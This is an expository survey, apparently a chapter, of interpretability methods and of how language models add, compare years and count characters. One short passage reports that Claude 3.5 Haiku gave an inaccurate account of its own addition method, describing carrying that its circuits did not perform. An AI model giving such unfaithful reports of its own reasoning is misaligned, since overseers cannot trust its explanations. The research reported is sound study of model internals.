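Networks that do one small task often have so few parts that researchers can study the neurons and heads one at a time. This often fails in a language model, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, probably due to superposition, and a single computation may involve many neurons.

An attention behaviour can also belong more to a layer than to any one head. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) examined a small language model in which one head attends mostly to the previous token. A researcher would normally label it the previous-token head, but the weights behind this behaviour extend across several heads in the same layer. Removing one piece of the query weights that spans those heads sharply reduced attention to recent tokens.

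Researchers have looked for simpler parts in a network's activations and weights, and have also tried to train networks whose neurons are easy to interpret from the start.

### Rewriting the activations

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For an activation vector x, it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

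x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which turns x into a list f of feature strengths, usually much longer than x. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds x by adding up the columns of W_dec, one column per feature, each multiplied by that feature's strength. A common training objective is to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

with the columns of W_dec held to a fixed length. The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero.

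In the earlier example of three colours stored in two dimensions, a good dictionary has one feature for each colour's arrow. Given the stored vector for green, (−1/2, √3/2), an encoder whose rows are the three arrows outputs 0 for red, 1 for green and 0 for blue, and the decoder returns the green arrow. A real autoencoder has to learn the arrows from the activations alone. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on language models and on networks that play Othello and chess.

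A sparse autoencoder lists the features present at one point in the network, but it doesn't show how they produce the features further on. An MLP layer's nonlinear neurons lie in between, so the effect of one feature depends on which others are present. A transcoder gets round this by imitating the MLP layer itself. It uses the same two equations, but x is now the layer's input, and training compares the decoder's result with the layer's output. A researcher can then put transcoders in place of the MLP layers and trace features through this *replacement model*. If an earlier feature s has strength f_s and decoder column d_s, and a later feature t has encoder row e_t, then s directly contributes

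f_s (d_s · e_t)

to t's input at the same position, apart from the rescaling that layer normalisation does.

Neighbouring layers often strengthen the same feature, which fills a circuit with near-copies. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *cross-layer transcoders* in 2025. A feature that reads from layer k can write to the output of that layer and every later one, so the estimated output of MLP layer ℓ is

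ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} f_k

plus a constant.

An *attribution graph* uses these features to show how a model reached its output on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the possible outputs, and "error nodes" for what the transcoder failed to reproduce. Its edges represent contributions like the one above, including those that attention heads move between positions. The standard version takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what the heads moved but not why they attended where they did. Researchers at Anthropic used such graphs to trace how a Claude model adds two-digit numbers.

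### Does the substitute compute in the same way?

An attribution graph describes the replacement model. It explains the original model only if both compute their outputs in the same way, and matching outputs don't guarantee that.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a known circuit in GPT-2 small. The model continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and in 2023 Hanna and colleagues traced this behaviour to MLP neurons that lower the logits of years before the given one and raise those of later years. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features and built the graph for the 1711 prompt.

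The graph did contain features that promote large numbers, and finding them did not require the painstaking interventions of the original study. But the features were less tidy than the neurons. The most influential one for the answer 18 promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another affected the output only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. A third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire also found a feature that promotes even years after odd ones and responds to pairs of opposites, as in "pros and cons". Some of this untidiness may come from selecting features on a single prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues combined many.

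A network with hand-set weights gives a clearer test, because its algorithm is known exactly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses one that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR means that the two inputs differ. It works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron computes ReLU(a − b − 1) and another does the same with a and b swapped. If a and b differ, exactly one of these two neurons outputs 1, and otherwise both output 0. Two more neurons treat c and d in the same way.
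2. One neuron in the second layer adds the four results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. It is positive only if both pairs differ.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, yet none of its second-layer features was ever active. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table, in which four features each responded to one of the input combinations that make the whole expression true and output the final answer directly. Cutting the connection between the real network's two layers breaks the network, but a researcher reading the transcoder's circuit would conclude that the network has no intermediate step.

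The training objective encourages this shortcut. It penalises active features but adds little penalty when an active feature writes to more layers, so doing the work early reduces the total penalty. Real language models show signs of the same effect. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders trained in a matching way had similar numbers throughout. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true circuits in GPT-2 small well enough to say which steps the cross-layer transcoder skipped.

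Even a real feature may not do what its label suggests. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that respond to the word "green" and raise the logits of green-related words. Both were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass, but only suppressing the second changed the answer, from green to red. The first connects mainly to later features for hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it changed the model's answer about the code for green. When a language model had to pick out the effective feature from a set of similar ones, also giving it each feature's downstream connections improved the right feature's average normalised rank from 0.446 to 0.355, where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5.

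A learned dictionary may also be no better than the neurons it replaces. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), report that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do, and they trace circuits directly through neurons. This agrees with the MIB benchmark, where autoencoder features were no better than neurons for locating a variable. Neurons that respond to several things can still be adequate units for some circuits, and unlike dictionary features, they are part of the network.

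### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids a substitute network by dividing the original weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

For an input x, a subcomponent outputs u_c (v_c · x), which is the vector u_c scaled by the strength of x along v_c. The sum can have more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can separate computations that are in superposition. A subcomponent can also span more than one attention head.

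Infinitely many sums give the same matrix, so the method needs criteria for choosing one. Bushnaq and colleagues look for four properties:

- *Parameter faithfulness*: the parts add up to the network's actual weights.
- *Minimality*: as few parts as possible matter for any particular input.
- *Mechanistic faithfulness*: the output stays the same when any combination of the parts that don't matter is removed, wholly or partly.
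- *Simplicity*: each part contains as little machinery as possible. The rank-one form enforces some of this, and a penalty on parts that matter too often encourages the rest.

To decide which parts matter, the method trains another network to give each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 for each input. It then multiplies each subcomponent by a number between g and 1 and checks whether the output has changed. A subcomponent with g = 1 must be kept in full, while one with g = 0 can be weakened or removed. A penalty on g pushes each subcomponent's importance as low as it can go without changing the output.

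In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) chose these multipliers at random. An earlier method stored a full copy of the network's weights for every part, which made it impractical for all but tiny networks. The random version was more efficient and recovered the correct mechanisms in several toy networks where the answer was known.

The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, also searches for the multipliers that change the output most, using gradient ascent. One reason for such a severe test is that parts can cancel out. If one part raises a logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both changes nothing, so they seem unimportant, but removing either one alone shows that the network uses them. The other reason is that a decomposition could contain a separate part for each training example, built to produce the right output for that example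 alone. Keeping only that part would match the network perfectly, but the collection would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. Restoring some of the other parts exposes this, because they interfere with the output.

### What the decomposition found in a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents. The decomposition used about 10,000 of them, and on average only 205 mattered at any one position. When they allowed between half and four times as many subcomponents, the number used hardly changed. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all of the extra features when given larger dictionaries, often by splitting a broad feature into narrower ones.

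The decomposition is far from exact. The model's loss on new text is 2.71. Keeping only the subcomponents with nonzero importance raised it to 2.94, a loss the model had reached after about 12% of its training. Searching for 20 steps for harmful ways to remove supposedly unimportant subcomponents changed the output moderately, but searching for 320 steps ruined it. Some of these subcomponents therefore do matter in certain combinations. The researchers don't want complete robustness, because a strong enough search can exploit random noise in subcomponents that the network isn't really using. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

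They traced one circuit for the text "< u , v", which the model continues with ">" with probability 0.547. The main steps are:

1. In the second layer, attention carries information from "<" to the position of "v". Part of this is routine attention to recent tokens, and part is a response to punctuation and formatting.
2. In the third layer, that information helps form a query for an opening delimiter. The query matches the key at "<", and the heads copy over which kind of bracket it is.
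3. Subcomponents in the last two MLP layers turn this into a higher logit for ">".

Removing the two MLP subcomponents with the largest direct effects cut the probability of ">" to 0.046. The model then favoured other closing delimiters, so it still had the information that a delimiter was open, but not which one. Removing the third layer's attention output had a similar effect, lowering ">" to 0.02 and raising ")" from 0.079 to 0.279.

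The full circuit has 158 subcomponents. When the researchers required only that the model still give the right answer with everything else removed at once, they found a circuit of 14, which failed completely under adversarial removal. This simple test also made the second layer's attention output seem dispensable, because removing it from the larger circuit left the probability of ">" near 1. Removing the same parts from the original model reduced that probability to 0.015. Many published circuits rest on such simple tests, so they may be smaller than the computations they describe.

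Even the larger circuit shows only how strongly each part influenced others on one prompt. It is not yet an algorithm, because it leaves out the function that connects the parts, and nobody could compute the model's output from it. By the grades used earlier, the work locates the computation but describes only some of its steps.

As a practical test, the researchers edited the model by hand. They picked a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They replaced its write vector u with one that raises the logit of "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small update to the weights. LoRA caused fewer side effects than the hand edit when trained on 947 examples. When trained on ten, it caused fewer side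 effects in the text around emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers chose emoticons because the model had subcomponents devoted to them, so this is a favourable case for hand editing.

### Training a network to be readable

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained language models on Python code with nearly all their weights set to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and zeroed the rest, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few places, so spreading one concept over many neurons uses up scarce connections.

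To measure readability, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as a single or double quotation mark. For each task they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of nodes that still did the task well when every other node was fixed at its average activation. A node here is much smaller than an attention head. It is one neuron, one channel of a head, or one point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight. The sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

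The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Suppose the code contains an opening bracket and quotation mark, which the model reads as one token, followed by some text.

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. Its query at the final position is always positive, so it attends to the opening mark and copies the value from there. A positive value leads to a double mark and a negative value to a single one.

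The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the nine used here. Gao and colleagues hope that having so few connections could eventually let people find such circuits by reading the weights, without choosing a task first.

A second circuit decides whether a list should end with "]" or "]]". One attention channel detects opening brackets, and its head attends equally to every token so far. The head's output is therefore proportional to

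(number of opening brackets) / (number of tokens).

A head in a later layer promotes "]]" if this average exceeds a threshold. For example, after 10 tokens a flat list with one opening bracket gives 0.1 and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 40 tokens, however, the nested list gives only 0.05 and is mistaken for a flat one. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list should make the list look nested.

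Gao and colleagues tried both and found that the model failed as predicted. Long nested lists caused errors in the complete sparse model as well as the extracted circuit, and in dense models of similar ability. The description therefore reaches the second grade of success. The bracket-matching network that Huang and colleagues decompiled also relied on averaging, but it avoided this failure because it counts in units of the start marker's share, which shrinks at the same rate as the text grows.

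These circuits were among the easiest, since the researchers chose three tasks that looked simple. Interpreting each by hand took about a day. In the third task, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, they could explain the main steps but couldn't separate every part cleanly. Some nodes in the string circuit also have other roles in ordinary code.

### Cost, scale and existing models

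Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making a model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both ability and readability. But Gao and colleagues could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability, and they think such networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

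They therefore tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used a four-layer dense model, and neither shows that the sparse and dense models carry out the whole task in the same way.

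The small circuits may also be misleading. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on children's stories and found smaller circuits in the sparse ones, clearly on two tasks and less clearly on a third. But the search for small circuits also succeeded on a nonsense task, saying "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for choosing "he" or "she". The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the search must have created it by choosing what to remove.

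Drori also ran the search 100 times on sentences with one male and one female name, where the right pronoun refers to the first. Many of the circuits it found failed when both names had the same gender, as would happen if they output the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it must have been using a different method. These experiments removed nodes by setting them to zero, which gives smaller circuits than replacing them with their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, and may be less faithful. Much like the 14-part bracket circuit, the results are evidence against this way of extracting circuits, but they leave open whether sparse training itself makes a network's real computation simpler.

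### Single weights and factored matrices

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights rather than extracting circuits. They removed one weight at a time, found the places in a large body of text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python rule describing those places. A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. Rules that applied to more than half of all positions didn't count.

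About 15% of the nonzero weights passed reliably in Gao and colleagues' model, compared with 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, 1.5% in Drori's dense model and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. The exact rates depended on which language model wrote the rules, but the four models ranked in the same order regardless. In one neuron that responds to numbers, different input weights mattered for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, a distinction that the label "detects digits" would hide. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes, and they can't express anything that depends on meaning or on tracking a state through the text.

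*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) factors the weights of an existing model instead of training a sparse one from the start. It approximates each weight matrix as W ≈ AB, where A and B are mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The method minimises the difference between hW and hAB for typical activations h, while limiting the number of nonzero entries.

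Replacing one matrix in GPT-2 small with a sparse factorisation matched the accuracy of transcoders with less than 1% of the data, and the resulting circuits needed fewer edges on all four tasks tested. The method also worked on one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B. Exact factorisations without the zeros needed more edges, so the advantage comes from sparsity. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small was harder because the errors accumulated, giving a loss of 3.90. Training the nonzero entries further on 20.6 million tokens reduced the loss to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a model trained to be sparse from the start on 2.9 billion tokens.

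These results concern the size of circuits more than their meaning. Yan and colleagues examined six of the most important units for naming a later year, and four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. They did not work out how the units combine to compare two years, which Hanna and colleagues had partly done for ordinary neurons.

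## Do language models use algorithms when they add, compare and count?

A language model picks up arithmetic from ordinary text, so it might learn a general procedure, memorise common sums, or do something in between. To find out which, researchers have studied how models compare two years, add two or more numbers, and count the characters in a line.

### Comparing years in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small usually continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) scored this behaviour as the total probability of two-digit endings above the start year's, minus the total probability of the others. The model averaged 81.7% on a scale from −100% to 100%.

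They found the circuit by path patching, using corrupted sentences in which the start year ended in 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, which raises the probability of wrong answers such as 15. The circuit consists of seven attention heads and the last four MLP layers:

1. The heads attend to the start year and copy it to the final position.
2. The first of the four MLP layers mostly passes information to the other three.
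3. The next two layers raise the logits of exactly those years that come after the start year. The last layer raises roughly the first 50 of them, which keeps the war from lasting too long.

When the circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received 01, the score was 72.7%, nearly 90% of the full model's. Swapping the two inputs lowered the score to −36.6%.

No single neuron can compare the years, because its activation only strengthens or weakens one fixed pattern of effects on the output years, and the cutoff has to move with the start year. In one MLP layer, the ten most important neurons each raised or lowered the scores of particular years, and their summed effects roughly computed "greater than".

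It is less clear how the neurons get the right activations. In the activations that reach these layers, the years lie in order along a curve, and a general comparison could use that order. But removing the linearly readable information about the year from the heads' output lowered the score only to 64.7%, so the curve can't be the whole explanation.

The circuit also works in some other contexts, such as price ranges, but it isn't fully general. It is active in some sentences where the correct answer is a smaller number, such as those that give the year a war ended and leave the model to fill in the year it started. The model then wrongly names a later year. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", the model doesn't use the circuit and repeats 32. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability.

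### Addition as a bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, came to a similar conclusion about arithmetic in larger models. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, using problems in which each number was a single token. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where the MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. This circuit kept 96% of Llama 3 8B's performance, measured by the logit of the right answer. About 200 neurons in each of those MLP layers, or 1.5%, were enough for a high score.

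Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. For 226 − 68, one of them is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other rules depend on a remainder, such as whether the first number is even. If one rule favours results from 150 to 180 and another favours results ending in 8, further rules have to separate 158, 168 and 178. The researchers call the collection a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work independently and in no particular order.

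They sorted 91% of the important neurons into such types. To test the types, they switched off all the neurons of one type, which lowered accuracy on problems that fit the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. They also used the numbers in each problem to predict which neurons it should depend on. Removing those neurons lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply.

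The label on a neuron is approximate, because a rule counted as a match if it overlapped with the neuron's activity by more than 60%. The experiments show that the neurons matter on the problems where their rules apply, but they don't show that the labelled rules alone would produce the answers. They also don't explain most of the model's mistakes. The problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but slightly less total support for the right answer from those neurons.

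In Pythia's saved training checkpoints, the heuristics were already the main source of correct answers at the earliest checkpoint that did arithmetic well, and the final set formed gradually. The checkpoints show no sign that the heuristics replaced an earlier method, a kind of switch that does happen in grokking.

### Addition on a helix

In two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and in Llama 3.1 8B, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something more orderly. They used sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models' activations for a number a fit the formula

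h(a) ≈ C · (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

where C is a matrix fitted to the data. The first entry grows steadily with a, and each pair after it places a on a circle that repeats every T numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix.

A model could add by rotation on such circles, as in the clock algorithm for modular addition. To add 36 and 59 on the circle with period 10, where each unit is a turn of 36°, the model would start with 36 at 216° and 59 at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, each unit is a turn of 3.6°, and the angles add up to 342°, the position of 95. The numbers 42 and 142 have the same position on each of these circles, but a model could distinguish them by the steadily growing part.

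To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers patched the fitted values, instead of the real activations, into runs with a different first number. In GPT-J, patching in the real activations raised the logit of the right answer by up to 8.34, and patching in the helix values raised it by 7.21. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect.

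They traced three stages in GPT-J's 28 layers:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the final position.
2. MLP layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b.
3. MLP layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits for the answer.

About 1% of the MLP neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. The researchers described the input to each of these neurons as a sum of linear terms and waves in a, b and a + b. Replacing the inputs with values from these formulas kept about 75% of the performance. This is a stricter test than switching neurons off, because the model has to solve the problems using the formulas' values.

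Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the computation that turns GPT-J's helices for a and b into one for a + b. Doing this by rotation would require something like the trigonometric identities that Nanda and colleagues verified in their small network, but the model may combine the helices in another way, as pizza networks do. The helix for a + b had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B. For some other tasks, including whole-number division and multiplication by 1.5, the helix captured less of what mattered than a general-purpose summary of the activations.

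### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic studied addition in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, using attribution graphs built from a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe two paths that work in parallel. For 36 + 59, they are:

- *Rough size*: features for "add something near 57" lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. This activates a feature for "the sum is near 92".
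- *Last digit*: a feature for a number ending in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. This activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

The candidates ending in 5 are 85, 95 and 105. Of these, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two paths together give the right answer. The rough estimate can be off by 3 without changing the answer, but an error of more than 5 would select the wrong candidate. The last-digit path needs no estimate, because the model has in effect memorised the table of one-digit sums. The model has no separate step that carries a 1 from the units to the tens.

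However, when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the school method of carrying the 1. The model presumably learned to explain addition from written explanations and learned separately to do it.

The feature for 6 + 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, the model has to predict the year of publication. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. The 6 + 9 feature also contributed to predictions in a table of astronomical measurements. A memorised list of answers to problems like "36 + 59" would not transfer to these contexts, so at least this step is a reusable part of a procedure.

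The study doesn't measure how much of the model's accuracy on addition the two paths explain. Most of the evidence about the model itself, rather than the transcoder, comes from interventions like the one on the journal date. It is still unknown how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition and which numbers to add. The researchers estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

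### Do the three accounts conflict?

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. A wave in a + b with period 10 is highest for sums with one last digit and lowest for sums whose last digit is 5 away. Someone looking for heuristics would call a neuron that follows this wave a remainder rule, while someone looking at features might label it "the sum ends in 5". Range rules likewise resemble the rough-size features, and slow waves and the linear part of the helix can supply the same information.

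Researchers still disagree about whether these parts carry out one compact procedure. In the helix account, the model builds a representation of a + b by a systematic operation on a and b. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as only part of a more complicated mixture, but they also studied multiplication and division, where the helix fits less well. Isolating the step that combines the two helices would help settle the question for addition.

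Later work found that models process the digits of a number partly separately, even when the whole number is one token. In *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025), "modular" refers to separate modules, not remainders. The researchers looked for groups of neurons whose activity depended on the units, tens or hundreds digits of a three-digit problem. They then copied one group's activations from one problem into another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. Copying the units group's activations from the second problem into the first should give 573, which is the answer to neither problem.

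The table shows how often the swap changed the model's answer to exactly the predicted number.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These answers would almost never occur by chance, so the groups do control separate digits. But the swaps often failed, especially in the largest model, and the groups were large. In Llama 3 8B, they included about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer studied, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. Many neurons evidently respond to a digit without being essential to the answer.

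The problems in this experiment also involved no carries, so the columns of each sum were independent. The experiment therefore leaves out what makes addition difficult. In a supplementary study of Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues report that the model uses the same mechanisms for sums with carries.

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of the instruction-tuned version of the same model to study carries. The probes could detect the form of the problem, such as whether the two numbers were equal, by about layer 14, and carries and the sum at about layer 19. They could reliably detect the separate digits of the sum only after layer 28. Under the logit lens, the right answer first became the top prediction between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30.

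This order is only weak evidence that the model finds the sum first and splits it into digits later. Each probe for the sum chose among ten neighbouring values, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in the last digit, so it could succeed without any representation of the whole sum. Baeumel and colleagues also changed individual digits by intervening in layers 15 to 24, before Yan's probes could read the digits reliably. A linear probe may therefore be able to read a digit only well after the model has started to compute it.

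### Carries as a noisy estimate

Models that write long answers one digit at a time start with the leftmost digit, which may depend on carries from columns they have not yet written. This problem mostly does not arise in the single-token studies. People avoid it by working from right to left.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, examined how Qwen3-4B copes with this when it adds three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the *carry potential*, and rounds it down to get the carry. If r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the total in the column after that, and so on, the carry potential is

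Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + …

For 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding Φ down gives a carry of 1, and the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6, as in the correct answer, 651.

If the model's estimate of the potential Φ is slightly noisy, a small error can push a value of 1.02 below 1, while 1.51 is safe. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 fit the model's errors best. With that much noise, a potential of 1.02 would fall below 1 about a third of the time, and one near 1.5 would almost never lead to a mistake. Actual errors followed this pattern well (R² = 0.80), clustering where Φ was close to a whole number.

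The geometry of the final layer matches this account. Activations form ten clusters, one for each output digit. Within each cluster they separate by carry, and activations with the same column total lie along a path that runs from one digit's cluster to the next as Φ increases. Most activations that produce errors lie in the gaps between clusters. To test this, the researchers took problems whose column total ended in 3 and pushed activations along the path between the clusters for carries of 1 and 2. The output switched between 4 and 5, and examples near the gap needed a smaller push than those deep in a cluster.

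They also used probes for the column total and the carry potential to catch and replace inconsistent digits, which raised per-digit accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a separate comparison, digits calculated from the probe's column total and the true carry were right 96.0% of the time, compared with 90.5% for digits calculated from the true column total and the probe's carry. Qwen3-4B therefore seems to add the digits within a column well, and its main weakness is the carry.

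This account describes what the model represents at the end of its computation, but not how earlier layers estimate Φ. It suggests a role for the rough-size path in Claude 3.5 Haiku, since that model also has to determine whether the lower digits push a sum into the next ten. The two models may do this differently.

A model can hold information about the right answer even when it outputs a wrong one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained probes on Gemma 2 2B to read the hundreds digit of a three-digit sum. With data balanced between right and wrong answers, the probes recovered the correct digit more than 90% of the time. They succeeded only in deep layers, although the two numbers being added were readable much earlier, so the probes were probably not just doing the addition themselves. Sun and colleagues think the probes refine partial,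 noisy information about the sum, which is consistent with a carry estimate near a threshold.

### How models fail at long addition

If these mechanisms matter in practice, they should help explain which sums a model gets wrong. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2025 and earlier to add pairs of random numbers with 1 to 100 digits and give only the answer. Every model that could not run code became less accurate as the numbers got longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could write short Python scripts.

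Two kinds of mistake account for 92.4% of the addition errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those by GPT-5. In a *misalignment*, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted by a few places. In a *close carry* error, it carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when a column adds up to 10.

A noisy carry estimate would produce close carry errors, because when a column adds up to 9 or 10, including any carry into it, the carry potential for the next column lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The errors also looked largely independent of one another. If a model fails on each close carry with probability p, it gets a sum with n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A random 75-digit sum has about 15 close carries, so a failure rate of 1% would make about 14% of such sums wrong. Bie and colleagues did not look inside the models, so the match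 supports the noisy-carry account but doesn't show that these models work like Qwen3-4B.

None of the mechanisms above explains misalignment, because they add numbers short enough to fit into one token, which leaves no digits to line up. The errors seem to depend partly on how the model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, and it was noticeably more accurate when a number's length was a multiple of three, so that no shorter token was left at the end. Models that read one digit at a time didn't show this pattern but made more misalignment errors overall. A full explanation of long addition would have to show how the model uses attention to match digits, which studies of two- and three-digit sums could not do.

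Transformers can avoid these failures. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a transformer specifically for addition and verified its algorithm and circuit, including on rare edge cases. It has no known failures. General language models have the same kinds of parts, but their training does not require a method that works on every sum. The error rates that Bie and colleagues measured are also specific to the models they tested, all of which now have more capable successors.

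### Counting characters to break a line

Some text is wrapped at a fixed width, such as 50 characters. To continue such a text, a language model has to predict where the next line break goes. It receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to determine the length of each token, keep a running total, work out the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word will fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

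The model represents the number of characters so far on a *manifold*, here a curve that bends through a few dimensions of the activations. The curve keeps neighbouring counts close together and places distant counts in clearly different directions. On a straight line, all counts would share one direction, which would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart. Giving every count its own direction would require many dimensions.

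Each feature is active over one stretch of the curve. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is in a particular location. The curve shows that the features are pieces of one continuous quantity, although in a list they would look like separate rules of the form "between 40 and 50 characters". The helix connects separate rules about remainders in much the same way.

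Attention heads then compare the count with the line width by "twisting" one curve relative to the other. A circle gives a simplified version of how this can work. Suppose a count c sits at angle wc and a width L sits at angle wL. The dot product of the two vectors is cos(w(L − c)), which is largest when the line is exactly full. If a head's matrices first rotate one of the vectors by wd, the score becomes

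cos(w(L − c − d)),

which is largest when d characters remain. Heads with different values of d could together estimate how much space is left.

In the last step, the model compares the space left on the line with the length of the next word. It represents the two quantities in perpendicular directions, like the axes of a graph. A straight line then separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't, so later layers can easily tell them apart. If 44 of 50 characters are used, for example, a four-letter word fits but an eight-letter word needs a new line.

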